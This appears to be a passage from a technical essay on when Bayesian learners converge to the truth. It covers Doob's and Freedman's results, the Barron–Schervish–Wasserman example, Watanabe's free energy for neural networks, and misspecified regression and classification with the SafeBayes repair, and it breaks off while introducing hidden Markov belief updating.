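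The true combination has a prior weight of 1/6, which limits the excess loss to 2.58 bits. But the three hypotheses with a heads bias make identical forecasts and have a combined prior weight of 1/2, so the excess loss is at most 1 bit. The learner's uncertainty about the denomination adds nothing to its loss. The mixture bound therefore guarantees accurate forecasts but not an accurate representation, which also requires the hypotheses to be identifiable.

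A false hypothesis whose forecasts differ only slightly from those of the true one loses weight to it, but slowly. If its expected extra loss is a millionth of a bit per observation, it takes about ten million observations to change the odds by a factor of a thousand.

### When the truth has a prior probability of zero

A coin's chance of heads can be any number between 0 and 1, and a uniform prior gives each exact value a probability of zero, which makes the bound of log₂(1/w) infinite. A direct calculation gives a finite bound. The learner gives each sequence of n tosses with k heads a probability of 1/((n+1) × C(n,k)), where C(n,k) is the number of such sequences. The true hypothesis also gives these sequences equal probabilities, which sum to at most one, so each is at most 1/C(n,k). The true probability is therefore at most n+1 times the learner's, and the total excess loss is at most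 log₂(n+1) bits, or about 20 bits over a million tosses. Although the total can grow without limit, the average excess loss per toss goes to zero.

The same idea works for independent observations in larger spaces. Instead of the weight of the truth itself, we use the weight of the hypotheses near it. Let w(ε) be the total prior weight of the hypotheses whose KL divergence from the truth is at most ε. After n observations, the expected excess loss is at most

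log(1/w(ε)) + nε

The logarithm accounts for the loss from finding this neighbourhood, and nε accounts for the loss from using hypotheses in it that are slightly wrong. If w(ε) is positive for every ε > 0, the average excess loss goes to zero. Statisticians call this condition the Kullback–Leibler property.

Ryabko proves that good priors exist very generally when each observation has finitely many possible outcomes. For any set of hypotheses and any forecasting method, there is a prior on countably many of the hypotheses that comes within about 8 log₂ n bits of the method's expected total loss, whichever hypothesis in the set is true. Over a million observations that is about 160 bits, plus smaller terms. (If the truth is outside the set, every such prior may do badly.)

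Low loss does not guarantee that the posterior is consistent, meaning that it concentrates around the truth. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that the posterior does so with probability one if the true hypothesis is drawn from the learner's own prior, the observations are generated independently from that hypothesis, and the hypotheses are identifiable. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a full proof of this very general result.

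The proof starts with any quantity that depends on the true hypothesis, such as whether it lies in a given region. The learner's estimate of this quantity after n observations is its expected value given those observations. As n grows, these estimates converge to the expected value given the whole infinite data sequence. That sequence determines the long-run frequency of every kind of outcome, and therefore the distribution of the source. Because the hypotheses are identifiable, only one of them has that distribution, so the limit is the true value of the quantity.

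Doob's theorem allows the posterior to fail to concentrate on the truth for some hypotheses, as long as their total prior probability is zero, so the prior itself determines which exceptions count as negligible. In the extreme case, a learner who is certain of one hypothesis satisfies the theorem but is wrong whenever another hypothesis is true. *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) notes that the theorem does not show whether a particular hypothesis is an exception. Miller argues that the exceptions can be very few with a sensible prior. If a finite list of numbers describes each hypothesis and the prior density is positive everywhere, the exceptions have zero volume. He accepts that the theorem is less useful in infinite-dimensional spaces, where there can be many exceptions even for a prior that looks sensible.

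### Freedman's infinite die

David Freedman showed in 1963 that when a source has finitely many outcomes, as an ordinary die does, the posterior concentrates around the truth if and only if the prior gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of the truth. A learner that spreads its prior over all the possibilities will therefore succeed. When there are infinitely many outcomes, as with a die that has a face for every positive integer, spreading the prior this way does not guarantee success.

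Diaconis and Freedman describe an example of Freedman's in which the true source is a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4. Outcome 1 has a probability of 1/4, and each later outcome is three-quarters as likely as the one before. Freedman constructed a prior that gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of this distribution, yet the posterior concentrates around the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4. The average outcome is 4 under the true distribution and about 1.33 under the one the learner comes to believe.

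A simplified version shows how this can happen. Capped hypothesis k rules out every outcome above k and otherwise matches the truth, with its probabilities scaled up to sum to one. It has a prior weight of 2^(−2ᵏ), and the wrong geometric distribution has the remaining 68% of the prior. Capped hypotheses with a large k give almost the right probability to every outcome, so every neighbourhood of the truth has positive weight. But a roll above k eliminates hypothesis k. After 1,000 rolls the highest outcome is typically about 26, and the surviving capped hypotheses started with a combined weight of about 2 to the power of minus 67 million. The evidence for them over the wrong distribution grows by about 3.2 bits per roll, and the total of 3,200 bits is far too little to make up for that low starting weight. Further rolls widen the gap, because eliminating the heaviest survivors removes more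 weight than the new evidence adds to the rest.

In this version the learner's log loss stays about 3.2 bits per roll above the minimum. The Kullback–Leibler property fails because every capped hypothesis gives zero probability to outcomes that occur, which makes its KL divergence from the truth infinite.

In 1965 Freedman proved that such failures are typical in a topological sense. For the infinite die, the pairs of prior and true distribution for which the posterior is consistent form a meagre set, which is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets. A set is nowhere dense if every open region contains a smaller open region with no points of the set. As Belot puts it, the typical prior gives positive weight to every open region, but its posterior is still inconsistent for typical true distributions.

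But some priors never fail. In one kind, the probability of outcome 1 is the length of a random piece broken off a stick of length one, the probability of outcome 2 is the length of a random piece broken off the remainder, and so on. Freedman showed that such priors are consistent for every true distribution, and that one of them lies as close as we like to any given prior.

Statisticians disagree about how much the failures matter. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) argues that the only justifiable conclusion from Freedman's result is that Doob's theorem lacks a condition. *Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions* suggests that the counterexamples may overemphasise situations in which Bayesian methods fail. According to Diaconis and Freedman, other Bayesians responded that nobody would use a prior like those in the counterexamples.

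### A location estimate that never settles

Diaconis and Freedman answered with a prior that a practising Bayesian had proposed. The learner estimates an unknown location θ from measurements Xᵢ = θ + εᵢ, where the errors εᵢ are independent and their distribution is symmetric around zero but otherwise unknown. It has a standard normal prior for θ and a Dirichlet prior, a common prior over all distributions, for the error distribution. The Dirichlet prior is centred on the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails. The overall prior gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of the true distribution.

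The failure arises because distributions drawn from a Dirichlet prior put all their probability on separate points, which leads the learner to expect exact repeats. Measurements on a continuous scale never repeat exactly, so the learner treats almost every one as a fresh draw from the Cauchy curve at the centre of its prior.

The estimate from the flexible prior is a weighted average of two others. One assumes that the errors have a Cauchy distribution. The other averages the midpoints between pairs of measurements, because two measurements at equal distances on either side of θ would count as a repeat of the same error. For some true error distributions, the Cauchy estimate comes to dominate as the data accumulate, so the flexible prior behaves like a rigid one.

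The rigid model can go badly wrong when the errors form clusters. Suppose the true location is 0 and the measurements are equally likely to be near 2 or near −2. Under the Cauchy model, the likelihood of a location θ after n measurements is roughly exp(−nH(θ)), where

H(θ) = ½ ln(1 + (2 − θ)²) + ½ ln(1 + (2 + θ)²)

H is ln 5, or 1.61, at the true location. Its lowest value is 1.39, at θ = ±√3, or about ±1.73. The difference of 0.22 nats per measurement makes each wrong location about five billion times as likely as the true one after 100 measurements. (A nat, the unit of log loss with natural logarithms, is 1.44 bits.) A small excess of measurements near 2 favours 1.73, and one near −2 favours −1.73. The excess keeps switching sides as data come in, so the estimate keeps jumping between the two wrong locations.

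Diaconis and Freedman smooth the two clusters into a continuous distribution with three peaks, the highest at zero, and prove that the learner's estimate still fails. With a large sample, the estimate is close to some wrong value γ about half the time and close to −γ otherwise. The ordinary mean or median of the measurements would converge to the true value. The Bayesian estimate would too if the error distribution had a single peak and fell steadily on both sides.

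Bayesians often reply that enough data will overwhelm any reasonable prior. Diaconis and Freedman accept this for smooth problems with few dimensions, but warn that in problems with many dimensions "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have". They suggest testing a prior on imaginary data before using it. Someone who tried this prior on data with three peaks would see the estimate jump about and have a reason to change the prior.

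### Good forecasts from bad hypotheses

According to *Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions*, Lorraine Schwartz proved in 1965 that the posterior concentrates around a particular truth under two conditions. The prior must have the Kullback–Leibler (KL) property at that truth, and a statistical test must be able to reliably tell the truth apart from the hypotheses outside its neighbourhood. The location example fails the first condition, because every distribution that puts its probability on separate points has an infinite KL divergence from a continuous truth.

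For independent observations, the Kullback–Leibler property is enough for consistency if we define neighbourhoods coarsely, so that two distributions are close when they give similar probabilities to fixed intervals. But Barron, Schervish and Wasserman (1999) point out in *The Consistency of Posterior Distributions in Nonparametric Problems* that a coarse neighbourhood contains many distributions that do not resemble the truth in any practical sense. They give an example in which the property holds but the posterior is not consistent under a stricter definition of closeness.

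In their example, the true source is uniform between 0 and 1. Half of the prior goes to a family of smooth densities that come arbitrarily close to the truth. Each density is labelled by its KL divergence t from the truth, and the prior density of t is proportional to exp(−1/t). This gives positive weight to every KL neighbourhood of the truth, but very little to the smallest ones. At t = 0.01, for example, exp(−1/t) is e⁻¹⁰⁰.

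The other half of the prior goes to jagged densities. Each one divides the unit interval into 2N² equal pieces, for some whole number N, and has a density of 2 on half of the pieces and 0 on the rest. The prior includes every N and every choice of pieces. Every jagged density is badly wrong, because it assigns zero probability to a region that contains half of the real observations.

Jagged densities keep posterior probability because there are so many of them. Suppose N is large enough for the n observations to fall in different pieces. About one jagged density in 2ⁿ has the value 2 at every observation. Each of these gives the data a density of 2ⁿ, and the rest give zero. The average over all the choices of pieces is about 1, which is also the density of the data under the true source. Over all values of N, the jagged half of the prior gives the data a density that falls no faster than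 a constant divided by n. At infinitely many sample sizes, the smooth half gives a far smaller density, at most a constant times exp(−2√n).

Barron and colleagues conclude that, with probability one, the posterior weight of the jagged densities has a limit superior of 1. This means that the weight comes arbitrarily close to 1 at infinitely many sample sizes, but not necessarily at every large sample size.

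The learner's forecasts are still excellent. Barron and colleagues prove that under the Kullback–Leibler property, the learner's average excess log loss eventually stays below any positive number, although they do not contrast this with the posterior's behaviour. In the example, their bound for the jagged half of the prior limits total excess loss to about 17 nats over a million observations. The surviving jagged densities all assign high density to the past observations but disagree almost everywhere else, so their average is close to uniform except for narrow spikes around past data.

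If the learner picked one hypothesis at random from its posterior at one of these sample sizes, it would almost certainly get a jagged density. Half the time, that density would give zero probability to the next observation, and the loss would be infinite. The learner is also almost certain, wrongly, that half of the interval is impossible, though it doesn't know which half. This doesn't show up in the log loss of its averaged forecasts, because the errors cancel in the average.

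Barron and colleagues rule out this failure by adding a second condition, that the prior weight of very rough densities must shrink exponentially as the sample grows. The posterior then concentrates on distributions that give nearly the right probability to every event, including events that involve jagged regions. Several kinds of prior meet both conditions, including one over histograms whose weight falls rapidly as the number of bars increases.

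### Belot's objection to convergence theorems

Belot objects that theorems like Doob's require Bayesians to be overconfident. A Bayesian learner's prior always assigns probability zero to failing to reach the truth, so the learner must be certain that it will succeed, even on problems where failure is typical.

In Belot's example, a learner sees an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s one digit at a time and has to judge whether it eventually repeats for ever, as the binary expansion of a rational number does. No finite number of digits settles this. Belot calls a prior open-minded if, whatever the learner has seen so far, some continuations would bring its probability for "yes" to at least one half and others would bring it below one half. One such prior gives half its weight to tosses of a fair coin and spreads the other half over all the eventually repeating sequences.

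Anyone who knows the prior can construct a sequence on which this learner never settles on one hypothesis. Suppose the sequence 0101… has a prior weight of 2⁻¹¹. After ten matching digits it draws level with the fair coin, and after 20 it leads by about a thousand to one. Irregular digits then eliminate it and the other repeating sequences with substantial weight, until the fair coin leads again. Repeating this process makes the lead switch back and forth forever. Belot proves that for every open-minded prior, the sequences on which the learner succeeds form a meagre set, although the learner gives that set a probability of one.

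Zaffora Blando reviews the replies in *Pride and Probability* (2024). Huttegger proposes a framework that ignores distinctions between events if only infinitely many observations could reveal them. Weatherson recommends imprecise probabilities. Others reject countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of countably many mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Elga argues in *Bayesian Humility* (2016) that Bayesians who reject this rule are free to doubt that they will converge to the truth. Nielsen and Stewart make a similar proposal in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*. But *Deceptive Credences* (2020) objects that the beliefs these two replies allow are deceptive rather than modest.

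Zaffora Blando keeps the standard framework and asks which problems lead to Belot's result. She finds that success is topologically typical for several classes of problems whose answers depend almost continuously on the data. But every sufficiently complex class contains problems for which success is atypical.

The topological notion of "typical" is a poor guide to what will happen in practice. Zaffora Blando notes that the sequences in which the share of 1s tends to one half also form a meagre set, although a fair coin produces such a sequence with probability one. The learner's prior gives the fair coin a weight of one half, so its total loss on any sequence, including those designed to confuse it, is at most 1 bit more than the fair coin's. Belot's objection still applies to anyone who cites Doob's theorem as independent evidence that a learner will succeed, because that certainty comes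 from the learner's own prior.

### Finite data and Watanabe's free energy

The convergence theorems apply to unlimited data. With finite data, a Bayesian neural network can favour a wrong hypothesis for a long time even if the right one is available. Sumio Watanabe developed a theory of such models, which he calls singular because many different parameter settings can produce the same predictions. Its main quantity is the free energy, which is another name for the learner's summed log loss in nats. For a large number of observations n, it is approximately

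free energy ≈ n × loss + λ × ln n

Here the loss is the lowest average loss that any parameter setting achieves, and λ measures how precisely the parameters must be set to achieve it. The prior weight w(ε) of the settings whose loss is within ε of the best shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, apart from smaller factors. The earlier bound, log(1/w(ε)) + nε, is then smallest at ε = λ/n, where it grows like λ ln n.

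In an ordinary model with d identifiable parameters, λ is d/2. In a neural network it is at most d/2 and can differ between regions of the parameter space. Suppose that the excess loss grows as the square of the distance from one perfect setting, and as the fourth power of the distance from another. The settings whose loss is within 0.0001 of the minimum then cover a width of 0.02 in the first region and 0.2 in the second. λ is 1/2 in the first, steeper region and 1/4 in the second, flatter one.

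The posterior gives more weight to the region with the lower free energy, which can be found by applying the formula to each region separately. Suppose one region contains the truth and another contains a simpler, slightly wrong account. The simpler account's loss is 0.01 nats higher per observation, and its λ is lower by 50. A gap of 0.01 nats could come from a mechanism that matters once in a thousand observations and adds 10 nats of loss each time the model ignores it. The two regions have equal free energy when 0.01n = 50 ln n, at about 54,500 observations.

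| Observations | Extra loss of the simpler region (nats) | Extra complexity cost of the accurate region (nats) | Region the posterior favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 345 | Simpler, by 335 nats |
| 5,000 | 50 | 426 | Simpler, by 376 nats |
| 50,000 | 500 | 541 | Simpler, by 41 nats |
| 54,500 | 545 | 545 | Neither |
| 60,000 | 600 | 550 | Accurate, by 50 nats |

The switch is abrupt. At 50,000 observations the odds are about e⁴¹ to one in favour of the wrong region, and at 60,000 they are about e⁵⁰ to one against it. In Watanabe's theory, the expected loss on the next observation is approximately the region's lowest loss plus λ/n, so the accurate region forecasts better from about 5,000 observations onwards, when 50/n falls below 0.01. The posterior still favours the simpler region for about another 49,500 observations because that region predicted the earlier ones better.

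If two regions both contain a perfect predictor, more observations never favour the one with the higher λ. Two parameter settings with identical predictions keep their prior odds, but two regions need not, because the data rule out more of the nearly correct settings around the steeper minimum. In the example with λ of 1/2 and 1/4, the odds in favour of the flatter region grow in proportion to the fourth root of n, which is a factor of about ten after 10,000 observations. If the perfect predictors in the two regions differ only on inputs that never occur in the data, the learner becomes steadily more confident about those inputs despite having no observations of them.

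These results describe the Bayesian posterior for large n, and the formula leaves out terms that can matter in smaller samples. Engineers train neural networks by gradient descent, which ends at a single parameter setting. The posterior gives more weight to regions with a low λ, and it is an open question how closely gradient descent follows this weighting.

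## Bayesian regression when every hypothesis is wrong

The limit on a Bayesian learner's excess loss holds relative to any hypothesis with positive prior weight, true or false. So even when every hypothesis is wrong, in the long run the learner forecasts about as well as the best of them, or better.

The posterior usually settles on the hypothesis in the set that forecasts best, but that hypothesis can be wrong about the quantity we want to know. In a regression with many features, the posterior can also go a long time without settling on it, because the learner forecasts better than that hypothesis does.

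### Convergence to the closest hypothesis

The hypothesis with the lowest expected log loss is the one closest to the source in KL divergence. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves that the posterior concentrates around this hypothesis, p\*, if the observations are independent draws from a fixed source and several conditions hold. The divergence from the source to p\* must be finite. For every hypothesis p, the average of p/p\* under the source must also be finite. Finally, the prior must give positive weight to every neighbourhood of p\*, where a neighbourhood is a set of hypotheses whose loss on each observation is nearly the same as that of p\*.

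The last condition limits the complexity of the hypothesis set. At each distance from p\*, a finite number of convex sets must cover the hypotheses. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. For every distribution p in the sets that cover distance ε, some power α between 0 and 1 must satisfy

average of (p/p\*)^α under the source ≤ e^(−ε²/4)

This guarantees that the data can reliably distinguish p from p\*. Because the sets are convex, the condition covers mixtures as well as single hypotheses. If a mixture of distant hypotheses forecasts better than p\*, no power satisfies the inequality for it, and the theorem may not apply.

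This cannot happen if the hypothesis set is convex, because the mixture would then be one of the hypotheses, and p\* is the best of them. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that the closest hypothesis in a convex set is unique and that the average of p/p\* is at most 1. They also show that a regression learner that wrongly assumes normal errors can still find the right regression function, which gives the average outcome for each input.

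When two hypotheses are equally close to the source, the posterior can still strongly favour one of them. Van Ommen (2015), in *Better predictions when models are wrong or underspecified*, considers a learner who tosses a fair coin but has only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 80% of the time and that it lands heads 20% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 100 tosses, a typical result of eight more heads than tails gives odds of 4⁸, or about 65,000 to one, in favour of a hypothesis that is no better than its rival.

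### A confident answer to the wrong question

Suppose someone repeatedly weighs a 500-gram object. The scale's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 gram, but one reading in a hundred is also 100 grams too high. A Bayesian learner assumes that all errors follow the bell curve, so its expected log loss is a constant plus half the expected squared error. The loss is lowest when the learner's estimate of the weight equals the average reading, 501 grams. After 10,000 readings, its posterior is centred near 501 grams with a standard deviation of 0.01 grams, so it is almost certain of a weight that is about 1 gram too high.

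Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, traces this sensitivity to log loss, which grows without limit as the probability given to an observation approaches zero. A few outlying readings can therefore move the closest hypothesis a long way, and more data of the same kind does not generally help. The posterior is also too narrow. Because the number of faulty readings varies by chance, the posterior's centre would vary between data sets with a standard deviation of 0.1 grams, ten times what its width implies. A hypothesis set that allows for occasional large errors would fix both problems.

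Linear regression with normal noise seems safer if the aim is to find the regression function. For a hypothesis with regression function f and noise variance σ², in nats,

expected log loss = (expected squared error of f) / 2σ² + ½ ln(2πσ²)

For any σ², the loss is lowest when the squared error is lowest, so the closest hypothesis uses the true regression function if it is available. The best σ² equals the expected squared error, so the closest hypothesis also correctly describes how accurate its predictions are, even if the noise variance is not constant.

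### Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment

Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, constructed a case in which the closest hypothesis has the true regression function but the posterior stays away from that hypothesis. For each observation they tossed a fair coin. On tails, they drew 50 features from a standard normal distribution and set the outcome to 0.1 times the sum of the first four features plus normal noise with variance 1/20. On heads, they set all the features and the outcome to zero. These easy points lie on the true regression function, so they look harmless.

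The learner chose among 51 nested models. Model 0 has only a constant, and each later model adds one feature. Every model has a single noise variance for all inputs, but the true variance is 1/20 at ordinary points and zero at easy ones. The closest hypothesis uses four features with weights of 0.1 and has a noise variance of 1/40, the average of the two true values. The prior favoured small models, but a uniform prior over the models gave indistinguishable results.

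As observations accumulated, the posterior moved to models with more and more features. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in a longer first version of the paper, report that the learner's squared error was about three times that of the closest hypothesis until there were 100 observations. The closest hypothesis has an expected squared error of 0.025, so the learner's was about 0.075. Always predicting zero would have given an error of 0.045. The learner was also overconfident, because it underestimated its squared error.

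When the noise variance was 1/40 for every input and there were no easy points, the same learner did very well, and the 46 irrelevant features did no harm. With easy points, the learner took much longer to recover when the number of features was raised to 100. It does eventually recover with any finite number of features. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that it never would with infinitely many, but they say that their experiments do not prove this. The failure also occurs with a single model that always uses all 50 features.

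They admit that the data source is "evilly chosen". The effect is smaller but remains when the easy points have a little noise and lie somewhere other than zero. They also cite work by De Heide on several real data sets, where their repair substantially outperforms standard Bayesian inference. Other common ways of choosing a model, including several forms of cross-validation, also had severe problems with the artificial data.

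### How bad hypotheses combine into a good forecast

While its squared error was three times too high, the learner's total log loss was lower than that of the closest hypothesis. A smaller example shows how this is possible. Suppose x and y are both 0 half the time, and otherwise x is 1 and y is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The hypotheses are straight lines through zero with constant normal noise.

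| Forecaster | Average log loss (nats) | Prediction at x = 1 | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope 0, noise variance 0.5 (best single hypothesis) | 1.07 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Slope 1, noise variance 0.01 | 48.6 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Slope −1, noise variance 0.01 | 48.6 | −1 | 1.00 |
| Mixture: 90% slope 1, 10% slope −1 | −0.78 | 0.8 | 0.82 |

(Log loss can be negative here because a probability density can exceed one.) Each steep line has a very high loss because a quarter of the observations are 20 standard deviations from its prediction. The mixture avoids this because one of its two lines is always right. At x = 0 the lines agree, so the mixture's forecast is narrow, and at x = 1 it has two peaks. The mixture's spread depends on x, as the source's does, while the spread of each single hypothesis does not. Its log loss is therefore far lower than that of the best hypothesis, although its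 prediction at x = 1 is 0.8 instead of 0.

The set of hypotheses is not convex, because a mixture of two bell curves is generally not a bell curve. This is easy to miss because the average of two linear regression functions is linear. Making the set convex would require hypotheses in which the noise at each input can be any mixture of bell curves, which van Ommen considers clearly impractical.

Convexity matters because it lets the bound on the learner's total loss constrain its forecasts. The bound limits the sum, over all steps, of the learner's expected loss minus that of the closest hypothesis. This sum stays small, growing at most like log n in the regression. In a convex set, none of these differences can be negative, because no mixture has a lower expected loss than the best hypothesis. Only a few differences can then be large, so the learner's forecasts must approach those of the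 closest hypothesis. In a non-convex set, negative differences can keep the sum small even if the posterior stays on hypotheses far from the closest one.

Van Ommen shows this in a polynomial version of the experiment, after 50 observations. The most probable model had a far lower variance at zero than the closest hypothesis, so it gained a lot on easy points. Its predictions were wrong elsewhere, but it lost less there than it gained on the easy points. The same reasoning probably explains why the trouble in the main experiment lasts until about 100 observations. Before then there are fewer than about 50 ordinary points, so a model with 50 features can fit nearly all of their noise, which makes its noise estimate small.

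Grünwald and van Ommen use the term "hypercompression" for cases where a Bayesian learner's total log loss on actual data is lower than that of the best hypothesis. The name reflects the fact that log loss is the length of the data after compression. Let m and q be the probabilities that the learner and the best hypothesis assign to the data. If the best hypothesis were true, the average of m/q would be at most 1, so by Markov's inequality the probability that m/q reaches e^K would be at most e^(−K). After about 90 observations, the learner's lead was so large that its probability under the best hypothesis was below e⁻³⁰, or about one in ten trillion. The unusually low loss was therefore evidence that the hypotheses were wrong.

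### A classifier that never recovers

Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, prove that a Bayesian learner can keep using bad hypotheses forever. The learner predicts a yes-or-no label from infinitely many yes-or-no features, and each of its classifiers uses the value of one feature as its prediction.

In one case that the theorem covers, the good classifier is wrong on 20% of examples and each bad classifier is wrong on 35%. The bad classifiers are all right on 30% of examples, and on the other 70% each is right or wrong as if by an independent coin toss. To give each classifier a likelihood, the learner assumes that the classifier's error rate is the same for every input. This is false, because the features show which examples are easy.

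After 100,000 examples, the good classifier has a total log loss of about 72,200 bits. Among the first 2^70,000 or so bad classifiers, one has probably been right on all 70,000 hard examples by luck. It has made no errors, so its log loss is close to zero. The prior weight of the k-th classifier is roughly 1/k, which puts the lucky one at a disadvantage of about 70,000 bits. It still beats the good classifier by about 2,200 bits, and the typical lead grows with more data. It will make mistakes on later examples, but by then another bad classifier has a perfect record. The posterior therefore keeps shifting from one bad classifier to another without returning to the good one.

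If the best classifier has error rate μ, the learner can remain at any error rate between μ and H(μ)/2, where H(μ) is the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability μ. The gap between μ and H(μ)/2 is largest when μ is 20% and H(μ)/2 is 36%. Grünwald and Langford also prove that the learner's long-run average error rate cannot exceed H(μ). If the best classifier is wrong 1% of the time, the learner's error rate may stay close to 4%, but its long-run average cannot exceed about 8%.

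The data contain enough information to find the good classifier. Grünwald and Langford show that a method that minimises an upper bound on each classifier's error rate always converges to the lowest error available. Their negative result applies to one common way of turning classifiers into probabilistic hypotheses.

### Hypothesis sets for which no prior works

In the regression and classification problems, the best hypothesis has substantial prior weight, so the learner's log loss stays low. Ryabko shows that a Bayesian learner can also do badly on log loss in what he calls the non-realizable case, where the source can be anything and the aim is to forecast as well as the best hypothesis on whatever data arrive. For some hypothesis sets, one forecaster achieves this in the long run on all data, but no Bayesian learner with a prior on the set does.

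Suppose there is one hypothesis for every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. At each step, the hypothesis gives probability 1/2 to the next digit of its sequence and probability 1/2 to a stop signal. On any sequence that never stops, the best hypothesis is the one with exactly that sequence, and its loss is 1 bit per digit. A forecaster who always gives 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each also has a loss of 1 bit per digit on every such sequence.

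A Bayesian learner has to divide its prior among the sequences. A sequence can begin with n digits in 2ⁿ ways, so finding the right one adds an average of at least n bits to the learner's loss. Its average loss is at least 2 bits per digit, twice that of the best hypothesis. It can do well on a few sequences by giving them a lot of weight, but whatever the prior, it does badly on nearly all the sequences a fair coin would produce.

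Adding the fair coin to the hypothesis set solves the problem. Ryabko similarly concludes that it is better to choose a set large enough to contain the source, even if no forecaster can then achieve a low loss on every source in it.

### Raising the likelihood to a power

Grünwald and van Ommen's repair is to give the data less influence on the posterior:

posterior weight ∝ prior weight × (probability of the data)^η

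With η = 1 this is standard Bayesian updating, and with η = 0 the learner never changes its prior. With η = 0.4, ten observations have about as much influence as four normally would.

This helps because it can make the learner behave as if the truth were among its hypotheses. Let p be any hypothesis, s the source and p\* the hypothesis closest to it, and suppose that the average of (p/p\*)^η under s is at most 1 for every p. Then each s × (p/p\*)^η is a probability distribution, except that its total may be less than 1. A standard Bayesian who used these distributions as hypotheses would have the same posterior as the learner, because the factors of s and p\* cancel. The distribution for p = p\* is the source itself, so the usual consistency theorems apply. In the example with two steep lines, the average for each line is 8.3 at η = 1 and falls to 1 at η of about one eighth.

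The right power depends on the unknown source, so the learner has to choose it from the data. Choosing the power with the lowest total log loss fails, because that favours powers near 1, where hypercompression lowers the loss. For each observation, Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm takes the posterior given the earlier observations and averages the log losses of the individual hypotheses, instead of taking the log loss of their averaged forecast. For the mixture of steep lines, the average of the individual losses is 48.6 nats, while the loss of the averaged forecast is −0.78 nats. SafeBayes adds up these average losses for each of a series of powers, which ran from 1 down to 1/256 in the main experiment, and selects the power with the lowest total.

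According to van Ommen, in the main experiment it usually chose a power of about 0.4 and quickly settled on the right four features. It needed about twice as many observations as in the version without easy points, as we would expect when half the observations carry little information. When the noise really was constant, it did slightly worse than standard Bayesian inference.

The main drawback of SafeBayes is that it is slow. A smaller power η slows convergence by a factor of about 1/η, and the computer has to calculate a separate series of posteriors for every power it tries. The theory is also incomplete, because the convergence theorem that Grünwald and van Ommen describe requires a limit on how much the densities of any two hypotheses can differ. Normal noise violates this condition, although they think it is probably unnecessary. SafeBayes also loses the low log loss of hypercompression,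 and van Ommen recommends standard Bayesian inference to anyone who cares only about log loss. SafeBayes finds the right regression function, but it still wrongly models the noise as constant.

The supplementary material of *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* confirms that SafeBayes cannot handle some misspecification problems. The faulty scale is a simple example. A power of 0.01 would widen the posterior to the correct 0.1 grams, but its centre would still be near 501 grams, because the power does not change which hypothesis is closest.

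Moving the posterior's centre requires a different loss. If the learner used absolute error instead of squared error, its best estimate would be about 500.01 grams. Jewson reviews many such replacements for log loss. Each requires choosing a scale, because doubling the loss makes the posterior narrower without changing the best estimate.

### Brittleness and coarsened data

The hypotheses in these examples are substantially wrong, but Owhadi and Scovel (2013) argue in *When Bayesian Inference Shatters* that even tiny errors can be dangerous. With Sullivan, they proved what they call brittleness theorems. One measure of error in these theorems is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For any distance, however small, and any amount of data, every parametric Bayesian model has another model within that distance that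 leads to the opposite conclusion. They infer that, without a separate analysis of accuracy, Bayesian inference about a complex system is about as trustworthy as picking an arbitrary value from the possible range.

For example, suppose a scale has no faults and its errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 gram. Someone uses it to weigh an object known to be between 490 and 510 grams, and records 100 readings to nine decimal places, all near 500. If we then change every hypothesis below 509 grams so that it gives zero probability to an interval a billionth of a gram wide around each reading, we move less than a ten-millionth of any hypothesis's probability. But the readings are impossible under the changed hypotheses, so the entire posterior is on weights of at least 509 grams.

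This change depends on the readings, so nobody could have made it in advance. It would also show up in the log loss, because the surviving hypotheses lose at least 40 nats more per reading than the original hypothesis of 500 grams. The theorems describe the worst case among nearby models, so they do not imply that an ordinary small error has such an effect. They do show that closeness in total variation does not guarantee a similar posterior.

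One response is to stop treating the data as exact. Jewson describes Miller and Dunson's coarsened posteriors, which condition on the data having fallen near the observed values. For the scale, a simple version would condition on the average of the 100 readings being within 0.1 grams of the observed average. The tiny gaps change the probability of that event by less than 0.00001 under any hypothesis, so they hardly affect the posterior. However, the learner has to decide how close counts as near and learns less from each reading. Jewson lists coarsened posteriors among the methods that raise the likelihood to a power.

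Researchers have proposed several ways of setting the power to which the likelihood is raised. Some are designed to find good predictors, and others to make the posterior's intervals contain the closest hypothesis at the stated rate. A single power generally cannot correct the uncertainty about every parameter at once.

A better hypothesis set would remove many of these difficulties, though Jewson warns that even very complex models can be misspecified. In the regression experiment, letting the noise depend on the input would be enough. Van Ommen thinks that anyone who looked at those data would probably have done this, but that the same kind of error may be much harder to spot in real data.

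## Hidden Markov processes, where the best predictor must track the hidden state

In the regression experiment, each observation was drawn independently, so a learner with the right weights had no further use for past data. Many sources have a hidden state that lasts from one observation to the next, such as the wear on a machine or the topic of a conversation. To predict such a source as well as possible, a learner must infer its current state from the observations so far. This is the best theoretical reason to expect training on prediction to produce a world model.

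The simplest mathematical version is a hidden Markov process, which has a set of hidden states. At each step it emits a symbol and either moves to another state or stays where it is, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A belief state lists the probability of each hidden state given all the symbols so far. It is a posterior over the source's current state, whereas the earlier posteriors were over hypotheses about how the source works.

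### Updating a belief by hand

Suppose a machine is either sound or worn. When it is sound, 10% of the items it makes are defective, and when it is worn, 50% are. After each item, there is a 10% chance that wear or a repair changes the machine's condition. An inspector knows all this but sees only the items. In the long run the machine spends half its time in each condition, so the inspector starts by giving each a probability of 0.5.

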